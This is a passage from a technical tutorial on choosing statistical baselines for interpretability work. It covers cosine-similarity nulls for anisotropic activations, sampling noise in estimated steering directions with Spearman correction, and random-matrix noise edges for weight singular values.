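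An uneven spread also changes the shape of the cosine distribution. *Axis Tour* (2024) shows that cosines follow a normal curve when no single coordinate dominates the inner product. When one direction dominates, most of the cosine comes from a single product of two random numbers. The distribution then has a tall peak at zero and long tails, so the usual multiples of the standard deviation give the wrong limits. In the 10 per cent example, about two in five unrelated pairs have a cosine larger than 0.05 in absolute value.

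The formula can also convert a measured standard deviation into an equivalent number of evenly used dimensions. Patrawala and colleagues' mismatched layer contributions in Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 0.033, which corresponds to about 900 dimensions.

### Average cosine and isotropy

Researchers often use the average cosine of random pairs to measure how anisotropic a model is. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) repeats an objection, raised a year earlier by Rudman and others, that the average cosine doesn't measure isotropy at all. If activations all lie on one line through the origin, half on each side, every cosine is 1 or −1 and the average is about zero, so the most uneven data possible would count as perfectly isotropic. A round cloud of points far from the origin has an average near 1, although its variance is the same in every direction.

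Their alternative, IsoScore, uses only the variances along the principal components. The published definition takes several steps, but they simplify to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{d_{\text{eff}} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

IsoScore is the effective dimension rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a test distribution with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four directions and 1 in the other 764, this rescaling gives 0.87, and Rudman and Eickhoff report 0.86. The 10 per cent example above has an IsoScore of 0.024.

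Rudman and Eickhoff warn that IsoScore is too low when computed from few samples. With $n$ samples, the estimate of $1/d_{\text{eff}}$ is too high by about $1/n$. For their test distribution, 700 samples would give a score of roughly 0.44. The error is small when the true effective dimension is far below the number of samples.

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, show clearly that average cosine and IsoScore measure different things. They trained Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models further on African languages and added a penalty for high average cosines. In Qwen3 8B, the average cosine in the final layer fell by 0.69, while IsoScore stayed the same to three decimal places. The average cosine of randomly chosen activations can't be much below zero, so in this 2025 model it must have started at about 0.69 or higher.

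The average cosine is still needed as a baseline, even though the objection is right about what it measures. The average cosine of random pairs gives the centre of the null distribution, and the effective dimension helps determine its spread. If a paper reports only one of them, readers can't judge whether a cosine of 0.05 is unusual.

Meyer and Buys also show that one baseline per layer may not be enough. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, languages with less training data had higher average cosines. Across 30 languages, the rank correlation between data size and average cosine was −0.95. Random English pairs would therefore be a poor baseline for a claim about a language with little training data, such as Wolof.

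### Changing the data

One way to deal with uneven activations is to transform them until the isotropic null is closer to correct.

The mildest transformation is to subtract the mean activation from every vector. This removes the upward shift but leaves the unequal variances unchanged. It assumes that the activations form one cloud with a meaningful centre. If they form two distant groups of equal size, the mean lies halfway between them, and cosines across the groups become strongly negative. Centring can also change the neutral value when comparing group averages. Diera and colleagues compare the average vectors of eleven programming languages after centring. If the eleven averages have equal lengths and sum to zero, the cosines between them average exactly −0.1, which becomes the neutral value instead of zero.

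The choice of centre also matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measured activations relative to the offset that an SAE learns, a natural-looking centre, and still found an average cosine of about 0.42 between pairs of activations.

Standardising subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend it, and found that the resulting cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. It works well when the large variances belong to individual coordinates, but it barely changes a dominant direction that is spread across thousands of coordinates, each with an ordinary variance. The result also depends on the coordinate system, so rotating the residual stream changes the standardised cosines even though it doesn't change what the model does.

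A researcher can instead find the directions of largest variance and project them out. In the 10 per cent example, removing one direction restores the effective dimension to 4,095. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen text encoders with up to seven billion parameters. In nine of them, a single coordinate had more than 1 per cent of the variance. On those nine, the best alternative to cosine had a rank correlation with the datasets' similarity labels that was 0.055 higher than cosine's on average, compared with 0.001 higher on the other ten. After Parupudi removed the top directions, cosine recovered most of what it had lost on the nine uneven encoders. As Parupudi notes, this also removes whatever else those directions contain. If the concept under study is one of the main ways in which activations differ, it will be removed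 as well.

Whitening, which Park and colleagues applied to Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, divides each principal component of the centred data by its standard deviation. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) measured the cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs of whitened 300-dimensional word vectors. Its variance was 1/310, close to the expected 1/300. They add that for data that is centred but not whitened, the inverse of the cosine's variance would serve as an effective dimension.

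*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies whitening to a test for social bias in word vectors. The test subtracts one set of average cosines from another, which would cancel an equal shift in all of them but not necessarily the effects of unequal variances. The paper argues that these effects could make a measured bias too large or too small.

Whitening changes the data the most. It gives directions with little variation the same weight as directions with a lot, even if the small variation is mostly noise. It also needs many more samples than dimensions. If we whiten 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions using a covariance estimated from those 500 alone, the cosine between any two of them is −1/499, regardless of the model or text they came from. This holds as long as the centred activations span 499 dimensions, the most they can.

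### Changing the null

The alternative is to leave the data alone and build the same unevenness into the comparison.

Covariance-matched random vectors are drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The researcher estimates the mean and covariance matrix from the activations, draws an independent standard normal number for each principal component, multiplies it by that component's standard deviation, rotates back to the original coordinates and adds the mean. The cosines between many such vectors form the calibration distribution. This method assumes that the mean and covariance describe the activations well enough. It loses clusters, rare extreme values and any other structure that a normal distribution lacks.

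Randomly pairing real activations preserves the uneven spread of the representations without requiring the researcher to assume a distribution. The pairs must lack the relation that the researcher is claiming. Two tokens from the same document may share a topic, for example, which makes the baseline too high. There is also less independent data than there are pairs, because each of 1,000 activations appears in 999 of the 499,500 pairs they form.

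Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared both kinds of null with the isotropic one. They pushed activations in the middle of GPT-2 small a set distance along a direction and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities, rather than a cosine.

Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's output far more than a random push of the same length, which suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. The random pushes in that comparison were isotropic. Lee and Heimersheim repeated it with pushes along the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors, and along the difference between two real activations. Both kinds changed the output much more than isotropic pushes did. In layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched pushes. The match was worse in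 some other layers, so this baseline did not fully explain the effect of SAE errors.

The better null also weakened a favourable result for SAEs. All the tested SAE dictionary directions had more effect than isotropic random directions. Compared with covariance-matched random directions, some had more effect and some had less, depending on the type of SAE and how many directions it used per token.

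Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier attempt at a realistic null, in which Heimersheim and Mendel had pushed each activation towards a covariance-matched random point. The direction of that push is the random point minus the original activation, so part of the push erases the original, which had a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim used differences that left out the original activation, real and covariance-matched directions gave almost the same results. For average effects in this model, the mean and covariance seem to capture most of what matters about real activations.

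### Which null for which claim

Randomly paired real activations are the best default baseline for a claim that two activations are related. They should come from the same layer and the same kind of text, and be similar in length and token position. Transforming the data first is reasonable if the researcher applies the same transformation to the random pairs, because the comparison then accounts for the transformation's effects.

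Comparing a learned direction with activations is less straightforward. For a fixed direction $w$ of length 1 and activations with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the standard deviation of the cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w}{V}}.$$

In the 10 per cent example, this is 0.32 if $w$ is the dominant direction and 0.015 if it is one of the others, so no single baseline fits every direction. If someone claims that activations about animals align with $w$, the natural comparison is the cosine of the same $w$ with activations about other things.

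Isotropic random directions are a weak control here. Their cosines with any set of activations have a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$, however uneven the activations are. A direction learned from activations tends to align with high-variance directions, so it can easily score higher than random directions without representing the intended concept.

The same problem affects comparisons between two learned directions. A difference of means cancels the shared mean, but the unequal variances remain. If the two classes don't really differ, the direction is averaged noise with the same uneven spread as the activations. The cosine between two such directions computed from separate data has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

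Uneven spread could matter for a result from Nguyen and colleagues, whose isotropic baseline puts a cosine of 0.05 three standard deviations from zero. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions for the same hint computed from different datasets had cosines between 0.30 and 0.64. These are at least 15 isotropic standard deviations from zero, yet steering had no effect on that model's behaviour. The directions may share something real that doesn't influence the output, or they may lean towards the same few high-variance directions. The isotropic baseline can't distinguish these explanations.

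*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) also divides each cosine by the isotropic standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{d}$, to judge whether a concept's steering vectors from text and images align, even though it reports how uneven the activations are. If the effective dimension were 98 in a 4,096-dimensional model, a score of 6 would drop to about 0.9 with the corrected standard deviation. A simple control would be to pair the text vector for one concept with the image vector for an unrelated one, which keeps the uneven geometry and the estimation method the same.

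*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a learned steering direction with three sets of random directions. The first is isotropic. The second is drawn from the span of the eight principal components with the largest variance, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.35. This null is very strict because it confines chance directions to eight dimensions. For the third set, *SteerCheck* randomly flips the signs of the differences between paired examples, much as in the study of search models, and then averages them.

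The flipped directions can still resemble the original one, because the flips rarely cancel a vector completely if every difference contains it. When this shared vector accounts for half the squared length of a typical difference, it also accounts for about half the expected squared length of the flipped average. A real and strong effect can therefore produce a null distribution with many directions similar to the original. *SteerCheck* measures this leftover alignment and states that it doesn't by itself make the randomisation invalid.

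The covariance of activations is usually the wrong basis for a baseline when comparing weights. At initialisation, the entries of a weight matrix are typically independent with equal variance, so the isotropic null is right. Training can give weight vectors a shared mean and unequal variances, in which case a better null compares vectors from the same two matrices that have no claimed connection to each other, such as the output weights of one neuron and the input weights of a randomly chosen later one.

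The covariance of activations matters again if the claim is about what the weights do. In the 10 per cent example, two neurons could have input weight vectors of length 1, each with a component of 0.3 along the dominant direction, and with their remaining components perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two vectors is then 0.09. But the neurons' inputs have a correlation of 0.98, because activations vary so much more along the dominant direction that it supplies almost all the variation in both inputs.

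## Sampling noise in directions estimated from data

Researchers estimate a direction from a limited number of examples, so each estimate is the true direction plus noise, and the noise vector can be longer than the true direction. Two estimates of the same direction can therefore have a small cosine. A random baseline doesn't account for this, because it only measures how large the cosine between unrelated directions can be.

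### How long the noise is

Take a difference of means with $n$ examples in each of two classes, and let $V$ be the variance of the activations within a class, added up over all dimensions. The average of $n$ independent examples misses the true mean of its class by an error whose squared length averages $V/n$. The subtraction combines two of these errors. They are independent, so their squared lengths add on average:

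$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{noise}\|^2 = \frac{V}{n} + \frac{V}{n} = \frac{2V}{n}.$$

Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, so $V$ is 4,096. The true difference between the class means has length 5, and the researcher has 100 examples per class. The squared length of the noise is 2 × 4,096/100, or about 82, so its length is about 9, nearly twice the length of the true difference. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the squared length of the estimated direction is about 25 + 82 = 107.

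Now a second researcher repeats the measurement with new examples. The inner product of the two estimates averages 25, because they have only the true difference in common. Their expected cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 2V/n} = \frac{25}{25 + 82} \approx 0.23,$$

where $\delta$ is the length of the true difference. Neither researcher made a mistake, and both measured the same direction, but their results are about 76 degrees apart. The table shows how many examples it takes to fix this.

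| Examples per class | Noise length | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 5.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A cosine of 0.23 is 15 standard deviations from zero for random directions in this space, so this baseline would correctly show that the two estimates are related. But a reader could easily take 0.23 to mean that they are only slightly related.

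Even the direction estimated from 100 examples per class can be used to classify about 89 per cent of new examples correctly, because the classes are still 2.4 standard deviations apart along it, compared with 5 along the true direction. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right direction.

Uneven variances across directions barely change the expected cosine, because the length of the noise depends only on the total variance. However, they make individual results less predictable. If one direction has 10 per cent of the variance, the standard deviation of the cosine between two estimates rises from about 0.015 to about 0.08.

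Matched pairs reduce the noise. If each example in one class has a partner in the other that differs only in the concept, most of the variation cancels in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.9 between partners, 100 pairs give as little noise as 1,000 unmatched examples per class.

### How noisy real directions are

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the same result in terms of $\kappa = n\rho^2/d$, where $\rho$ is the true difference divided by the standard deviation in one dimension. If a researcher splits one sample of $n$ examples per class into two halves, the directions from the halves have an expected cosine of about

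$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}.$$

For two full samples of $n$ per class, the 4 becomes a 2. In the worked example, $\kappa$ is 0.61, so directions estimated from two halves of the first researcher's data would have a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

Varshney then measured $\rho$ for the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found values between 33 and 61, compared with 5 in the worked example. With 256 prompts per class, the cosine between halves was 0.979 to 0.994, and the formula was accurate to within 0.001. Sampling noise is negligible here. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so some of the large difference between them may be in style.

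Other directions are much noisier. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated sentiment directions in four open models from pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed. The average cosine between directions from two separate sets of about 30 pairs was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

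Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. In one Gemma 4 model, the Yoruba directions had an average cosine of 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, but a probe at the same layer classified 62.5 per cent of new messages correctly. The probes' weights were less reproducible than the differences of means in all 23 comparisons. For English in the same Gemma model, the cosines were 0.52 for probe weights and 0.86 for differences of means.

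*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports higher figures for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Most steering vectors computed from 100 samples had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector computed from 500. But the 100 samples were among the 500, so the two vectors shared some of their noise. If the samples are independent, a cosine of 0.9 with this overlap corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100.

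### Measuring a ceiling

A researcher can measure how far noise lowers a cosine by estimating the same direction twice, from separate halves of the data. The cosine between the two estimates is a ceiling for comparisons with other directions. Nguyen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.26 between two versions of a direction in Gemma-3 4B. Noise could explain most of the difference between the versions if the ceiling were 0.3, but not if it were 0.9.

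*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to compare the directions for false negatives and false positives. It splits the patients into halves, computes both directions in each half, and compares the cosine between the two directions with these ceilings instead of with 1.

The halves must be independent, and a random split doesn't guarantee this. Huang (2026), in *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens*, gives an example from experiments in which scientists switch off a gene in many cells and then check whether two random halves of those cells show the same effect. Switching off genes that the cells don't use should have no effect to reproduce, yet random halves agreed on the direction of the effect in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. Halves that came from separately modified cells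 agreed in 48 to 55 per cent, about what chance would give.

The cells descend from a small number of ancestors, so a random split puts relatives in both halves. Prompts written from the same template, or by the same person, could cause the same problem in a language model. To avoid it, Said and colleagues kept all pairs on the same topic in the same half. They note that their three authors per language wrote about different topics, so the split does not separate the effect of author from that of topic.

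A high ceiling also doesn't show that the direction represents the intended concept. In one model, Said and colleagues' most reproducible Yoruba direction had an agreement of 0.94, but its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997.

A researcher can check how much a direction found by optimisation varies by retraining with a different random seed. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found low cosines between learned steering vectors and a simple difference of activations meant to do the same job. But vectors learned with different seeds also had low cosines with each other, so the first result is weak evidence that the learned and simple vectors work differently. Many directions may work, rather than one true direction hidden by noise. Braun similarly found that steering vectors from different styles of prompt pointed in different directions but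 worked about equally well.

The ceiling doesn't apply if the two estimates use the same examples. Varshney computed refusal directions before and after quantising the Qwen model (storing its weights with fewer bits), using the same 89 prompts per class. The 8-bit version's direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, because sharing the prompts removed most of the noise from the comparison. Directions estimated from separate halves of the data in the 8-bit model had a cosine of only 0.983. For the 4-bit version, the cosine with the original was 0.965, about three standard deviations below that model's split-half value of 0.980. Varshney concludes that the direction rotated, and the evidence is good, because sharing prompts should have raised the cosine.

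### Correcting for noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for noisy measurements in 1904. Suppose two true directions have a cosine of $c$. Noise in each estimate lowers the observed cosine by a factor equal to that estimate's cosine with its own true direction. A researcher can't measure this factor directly, but its square is the expected cosine between two independent estimates. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are these ceilings for the two directions, then

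$$c \approx \frac{\text{observed cosine}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}.$$

With ceilings of 0.23, an observed cosine of 0.12 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.5.

The ceilings have to apply to the same sample size as the estimates. Each half has only half the data, so researchers usually use the Spearman–Brown formula to convert the agreement between halves, $r$, into the agreement expected between two full samples, $2r/(1+r)$. In the worked example, this converts 0.13 into 0.23.

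*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how irrelevant text in a prompt changes eight models' accuracy on each question, and finds that the changes in one model hardly correlate with those in another. It uses the correction to rule out noise as the explanation. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the reliability of every model's scores was at least 0.75, so noise could reduce a correlation by at most a quarter, too little to hide a strong one.

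Said and colleagues compared directions estimated from text written by native speakers with directions estimated from translations. For machine-translated Yoruba in the AfroLlama model, the cosine was 0.16. If the true directions were identical, noise would have lowered the cosine only to about 0.57, so the directions probably differ. For human-translated Yoruba in the Gemma model, the cosine was 0.06, but the estimates were so noisy that the expected value for identical directions was only 0.08. This cosine is therefore almost no evidence about whether the directions differ.

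The correction is misleading if the two estimates share noise. When Said and colleagues translated native text into English and back, the cosine between the resulting direction and the original one exceeded the value expected for identical directions in all 15 comparisons. In one comparison, the cosine was 0.89 and the expected value was 0.81, which gives a corrected cosine of 1.09. The back-translated sentences were derived from the native ones, so the errors in the two estimates were not independent.

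The correction is also unstable when a ceiling is close to zero. One set of translations had a split-half agreement of 0.009, and correcting its cosine with the native direction gives about 1.6. Another set had a negative agreement, so the correction is undefined.

Halves that are not independent cause the opposite error, making the ceiling too high and the correction too small. Using the Spearman–Brown formula will not expose the problem. For genes with no effect, Huang used it to predict how the correlation between random halves would grow with more cells. The predicted value was 0.25 and the observed value was 0.24, even though the whole correlation came from related cells.

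### When two directions share a control

Reusing data can also make unrelated directions look alike. In the earlier example, subtracting the mean of the same control group C from the means of A and B gave two similar directions, although the three groups did not really differ. Each difference has an expected squared length of $2V/n$. The error in C is in both, so their inner product averages $V/n$. With equal group sizes, the expected cosine is about

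$$\frac{V/n}{2V/n} = 0.5.$$

The expected cosine between the two vectors depends on the size of the control group relative to the other groups. With $n$ examples in each of A and B and $m$ in C, it is $n/(n+m)$, so it falls to 0.1 when C is nine times the size of A or B and rises to 0.8 when C is a quarter of the size. The number of dimensions doesn't change it, and neither does enlarging all three groups in proportion, because that shortens both vectors equally.

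Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, derived the equivalent result for correlations and confirmed it in simulations. They also tested it on real measurements of gene activity. Subtracting one randomly chosen gene's activity from that of all the others raised the average correlation between random pairs of genes from 0.01–0.20 to 0.58–0.72, depending on how they had prepared the data.

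The effect also occurs when the groups differ. In the worked example, suppose A and B differ from the control by perpendicular vectors, each of length 5. With a shared control group of 100, the expected cosine between the estimates is (0 + 41)/107, or about 0.38. Two perpendicular concepts would look more alike than two independent estimates of the same concept, whose expected cosine is 0.23.

Sharing the concept examples between estimates has a similar effect. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies directions computed as the mean of some concept examples minus the mean of $N$ random examples. It proves that the total variance of the direction is $V/N$ when only the random examples are redrawn, which leaves out the noise from the concept examples. In the worked example, redrawing only one class would give an average cosine of 0.62 between estimates, compared with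 0.23 when both are redrawn.

Using a separate control sample for each direction removes the shared error. If no new data is available, the researcher can split the existing control group in two, but each control mean then comes from half as many examples, so the squared noise length rises from $2V/n$ to $3V/n$.

Separate samples don't help if the controls differ consistently from everything else. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes this problem in experiments that modify genes. If the untreated control cells have a systematic bias, all the modified cells appear to have changed in a similar direction. A model that predicts the average change for every gene then scores well without learning anything about individual genes. The paper suggests using all the modified cells as the reference instead.

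In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed directions for four emotions in the speech model Moshi by subtracting the mean of neutral recordings from the mean for each emotion. When Kuli recomputed the directions from separate halves of the ten speakers, the similarity between emotions fell by about a third. Kuli attributes this drop to the directions no longer sharing speakers, but they no longer shared neutral recordings either, which may explain part of it.

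Much of the similarity remained across separate speakers. The direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Since 0.65 is the ceiling, the two emotions are almost indistinguishable by this method. They may share a feature such as energetic speech, or they may just differ from neutral recordings in the same way. Sadness was much more distinct: its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion. Steering towards sadness worked, but when Kuli steered the model towards anger, a classifier rated the resulting speech as happy more strongly than angry.

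### A floor and a ceiling for weight updates

Altaf measured both a floor and a ceiling for the directions of weight updates. For each weight matrix, Altaf compared the 16 output directions in which the update is strongest with the 16 strongest from another training run. The overlap is the sum of the squared cosines between all 256 pairs of directions, one from each set, divided by 16. It is 1 if the sets span the same subspace.

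For random subspaces of an $m$-dimensional output, each squared cosine averages $1/m$, so the expected overlap is $16/m$. In Qwen2.5-0.5B this ranges from 0.003 for the matrices with the widest outputs to 0.125 for those with the narrowest, and averages 0.04. Altaf trained on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code. For the ceiling, Altaf repeated each run with a different seed and a new sample of the same kind of data.

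| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Different kinds of data | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Same kind of data, different seed | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.34 to 0.51 |

In Qwen, an overlap of 0.2 is about two-thirds of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so most of the reproducible overlap doesn't depend on the kind of data. In SmolLM2, the overlap between directions from different kinds of data is only about a quarter of the way up, so the kind of data affects the directions much more.

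Altaf also trained Qwen on human preferences using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. A control run used the same pairs of answers but swapped the labels in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65 per cent of the time, and the control did so 51 per cent of the time.

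The overlap between the two updates was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 overlap between the real-preference update and a second run of the same training. Without the second run as a ceiling, the 0.27 could have suggested that learning real preferences had changed most of the directions. Altaf concludes that almost none of the update's direction came from learning the preferences, at least at the modest strength of learning in these runs.

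This comparison slightly favours Altaf's conclusion. The second run used a new sample of preference pairs, while the control used the same pairs as the original run and kept half of their labels. The shared data probably raised the control's overlap and could have hidden a real effect of the preferences. Repeating the original run on the same pairs with only the seed changed would give a fairer ceiling.

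## The singular values of a random matrix

Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions of each weight update. Even a matrix of random numbers has 16 strongest directions, so a researcher also needs to know how large the singular values of pure noise are. Random matrix theory predicts these values precisely for large matrices.

### The bulk and the noise edge

Take an $m$ by $n$ matrix with independent entries that have mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which two mathematicians published in 1967, describes its singular values when $m$ and $n$ are large. They fill the range from

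$$s\,|\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{n}| \quad \text{to} \quad s\,(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}).$$

Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) list the conditions in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*. The matrix entries must be independent and follow the same distribution, with mean zero and finite variance, but they don't have to be normally distributed.

The scale of this range can be checked from the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared entries, about $mns^2$. In a square matrix, the $n$ squared singular values therefore average about $ns^2$, so a typical singular value is about $s\sqrt{n}$ and the largest is twice that.

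The singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 random matrix with $s = 0.02$ range from close to zero to about 0.02 × (64 + 64) = 2.56, and half of them are below 1.03. Researchers call this range the bulk, its upper end the noise edge, and any singular value clearly above the edge an outlier. A 4,096 by 1,024 matrix with the same kind of entries has singular values from about 0.64 to 1.92, so its smallest is a third of its largest.

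The largest singular value varies a little from one random matrix to the next, following the Tracy-Widom distribution. In the square example, it averages 2.556 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and exceeds 2.57 in about one matrix in a thousand. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) corrects the edge for this variation, which would raise it only from 2.560 to 2.561 in this example.

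### Detecting a signal and recovering it

Suppose training adds a weak pattern to this noise. The pattern is a rank-one matrix, which responds to a single input direction and writes to a single output direction, and its one non-zero singular value is its strength, $\theta$. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that such a pattern moves the largest singular value only if its strength is above a critical threshold. For independent entries, the threshold is

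$$s\,(mn)^{1/4},$$

or 1.28 in the example, half the noise edge. Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge, and its singular vector is almost perpendicular to the true direction.

Above the threshold, an outlier emerges. For a square matrix, its size and the squared cosine between its singular vector and the true direction are

$$\theta + \frac{ns^2}{\theta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{ns^2}{\theta^2}.$$

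Noise therefore inflates a signal of strength 2 to 2 + 1.64/2 = 2.82. The squared cosine is 0.59, a cosine of about 0.77. Nishikawa and colleagues checked the more general formula on simulated 100 by 200 matrices with two hidden signals. The squared cosines averaged 0.940 and 0.859, and the formula gave 0.939 and 0.860.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, worked out which singular values to keep in order to get as close as possible to the matrix underneath the noise. Their threshold for a square matrix is

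$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{3}}\, s\sqrt{n},$$

which is 2.96 in the example. The outlier at 2.82 falls below it, so they would discard this outlier, even though it is more than 60 standard deviations above the largest singular value of pure noise.

The two criteria differ because detecting a signal is easier than reconstructing it. Keeping the outlier adds a component that is too strong (2.82 instead of 2) and points partly in the wrong direction, so the sum of squared errors is 5.3. Removing the outlier loses the signal, but the error is only $2^2 = 4$. The table gives both errors for other signal strengths.

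| True strength | Observed singular value | Cosine with the true direction | Squared error if kept | Squared error if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.56 | 0 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.59 | 0.52 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.55 | 0.90 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 5.33 | 0.97 | 3.6 | 25.0 |

The errors are equal at a true strength of 2.22, which appears as 2.96. Gavish and Donoho conclude that the common practice of cutting near the edge is "asymptotically inadmissible", meaning that another threshold is never worse and sometimes better. Keeping the direction but shrinking its strength gives a lower error than either option. For the signal of strength 2, a strength of 1.18 reduces the error to 2.6.

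Interpretability researchers usually want to know whether a learned direction exists at all, and the noise edge is the right threshold for that. But when the singular vector has a cosine of 0.77 with the learned direction, noise makes up 41 per cent of its squared length, which matters for anyone interpreting the vector.

### Estimating the noise level

In a trained network, $s$ has to be estimated. The standard deviation of all the entries includes whatever training added, so it tends to be too high. The median singular value is safer because a few outliers barely change it. In a square noise matrix the median is $0.81\,s\sqrt{n}$, so dividing it by $0.81\sqrt{n}$ estimates $s$.

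Using the wrong divisor can create many false outliers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) divides the median squared singular value by one plus the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a square noise matrix, the result is about a third of the value that belongs in the standard edge formula. Using it there would put the edge at 1.46 instead of 2.56 in the example, and 31 per cent of pure-noise singular values would count as outliers.

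Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the noise level to the bulk. In the first layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, 226 of 1,024 singular values lay above the edge with one method and 260 with the other. In a 4,096-wide layer of the image classifier AlexNet, also trained on CIFAR-10, both methods gave 10. They note that the law generally fitted the CIFAR-10 networks less well than networks trained on handwritten digits.

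### When the assumptions fail

Small departures from the law's assumptions can also produce outliers. If the entries in the 4,096 by 4,096 example average 0.001 instead of zero, this adds a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 0.001 × 4,096 = 4.1, which produces an outlier at 4.5. The shift is only a twentieth of an entry's standard deviation, but it is the same in all 16.8 million entries.

Unequal variances have a similar effect. A single row whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.06 has a length of about 3.8, and a matrix's largest singular value is at least the length of its longest row. The resulting outlier shows that one output has large weights, but it isn't evidence that those weights form a pattern.

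The usual remedy is to replace the formula with simulated or shuffled matrices. The psychologist John Horn introduced the idea in 1965 for factor analysis, which explains scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. His method, parallel analysis, generates random data for the same number of people and tests, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average eigenvalue of the same rank in the random data. For a weight matrix, there are three obvious ways to build the comparison.

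- Shuffling the entries keeps their exact distribution, including a non-zero mean and any extreme values. The outlier at 4.5 would appear in the shuffled copies too, so nobody would mistake it for a learned pattern. Shuffling the whole matrix spreads the large entries of an unusual row over all the rows, so a researcher who wants to account for row sizes should shuffle within each row.
- The initial weights are the natural baseline for a network trained from scratch, if they are available. However, many training methods steadily shrink the weights. If the noise has shrunk from 0.02 to 0.01, its edge has dropped from 2.56 to 1.28. A learned signal of strength 1.5 now appears at about 1.77, well above the current noise but below the initial edge.
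- Normally distributed entries with the same variance are the simplest choice, and for a large matrix they give almost the same answer as the formula. They share its blind spots about means and rows, unless the researcher matches those as well.

Shuffling a matrix's entries and drawing random entries with the same variance both keep the variance that came from learning, so strong learned patterns make the null distribution of singular values too wide and can hide weaker patterns.

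A more general law allows unequal variances and correlations. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) fits one to GPT-2's table of 50,257 token vectors, each with 768 dimensions, and finds about 10 to 30 outliers above a smooth bulk. But it estimates the noise covariance from the same table. The table has 65 times as many rows as columns, so noise barely changes the singular values. A null with the table's own covariance would therefore fit closely even if the bulk contained a lot of learned structure.

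### Do the small singular values matter?

Singular values inside the bulk can look like noise. The physicists Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow have published evidence both for and against the idea that the network doesn't need them.

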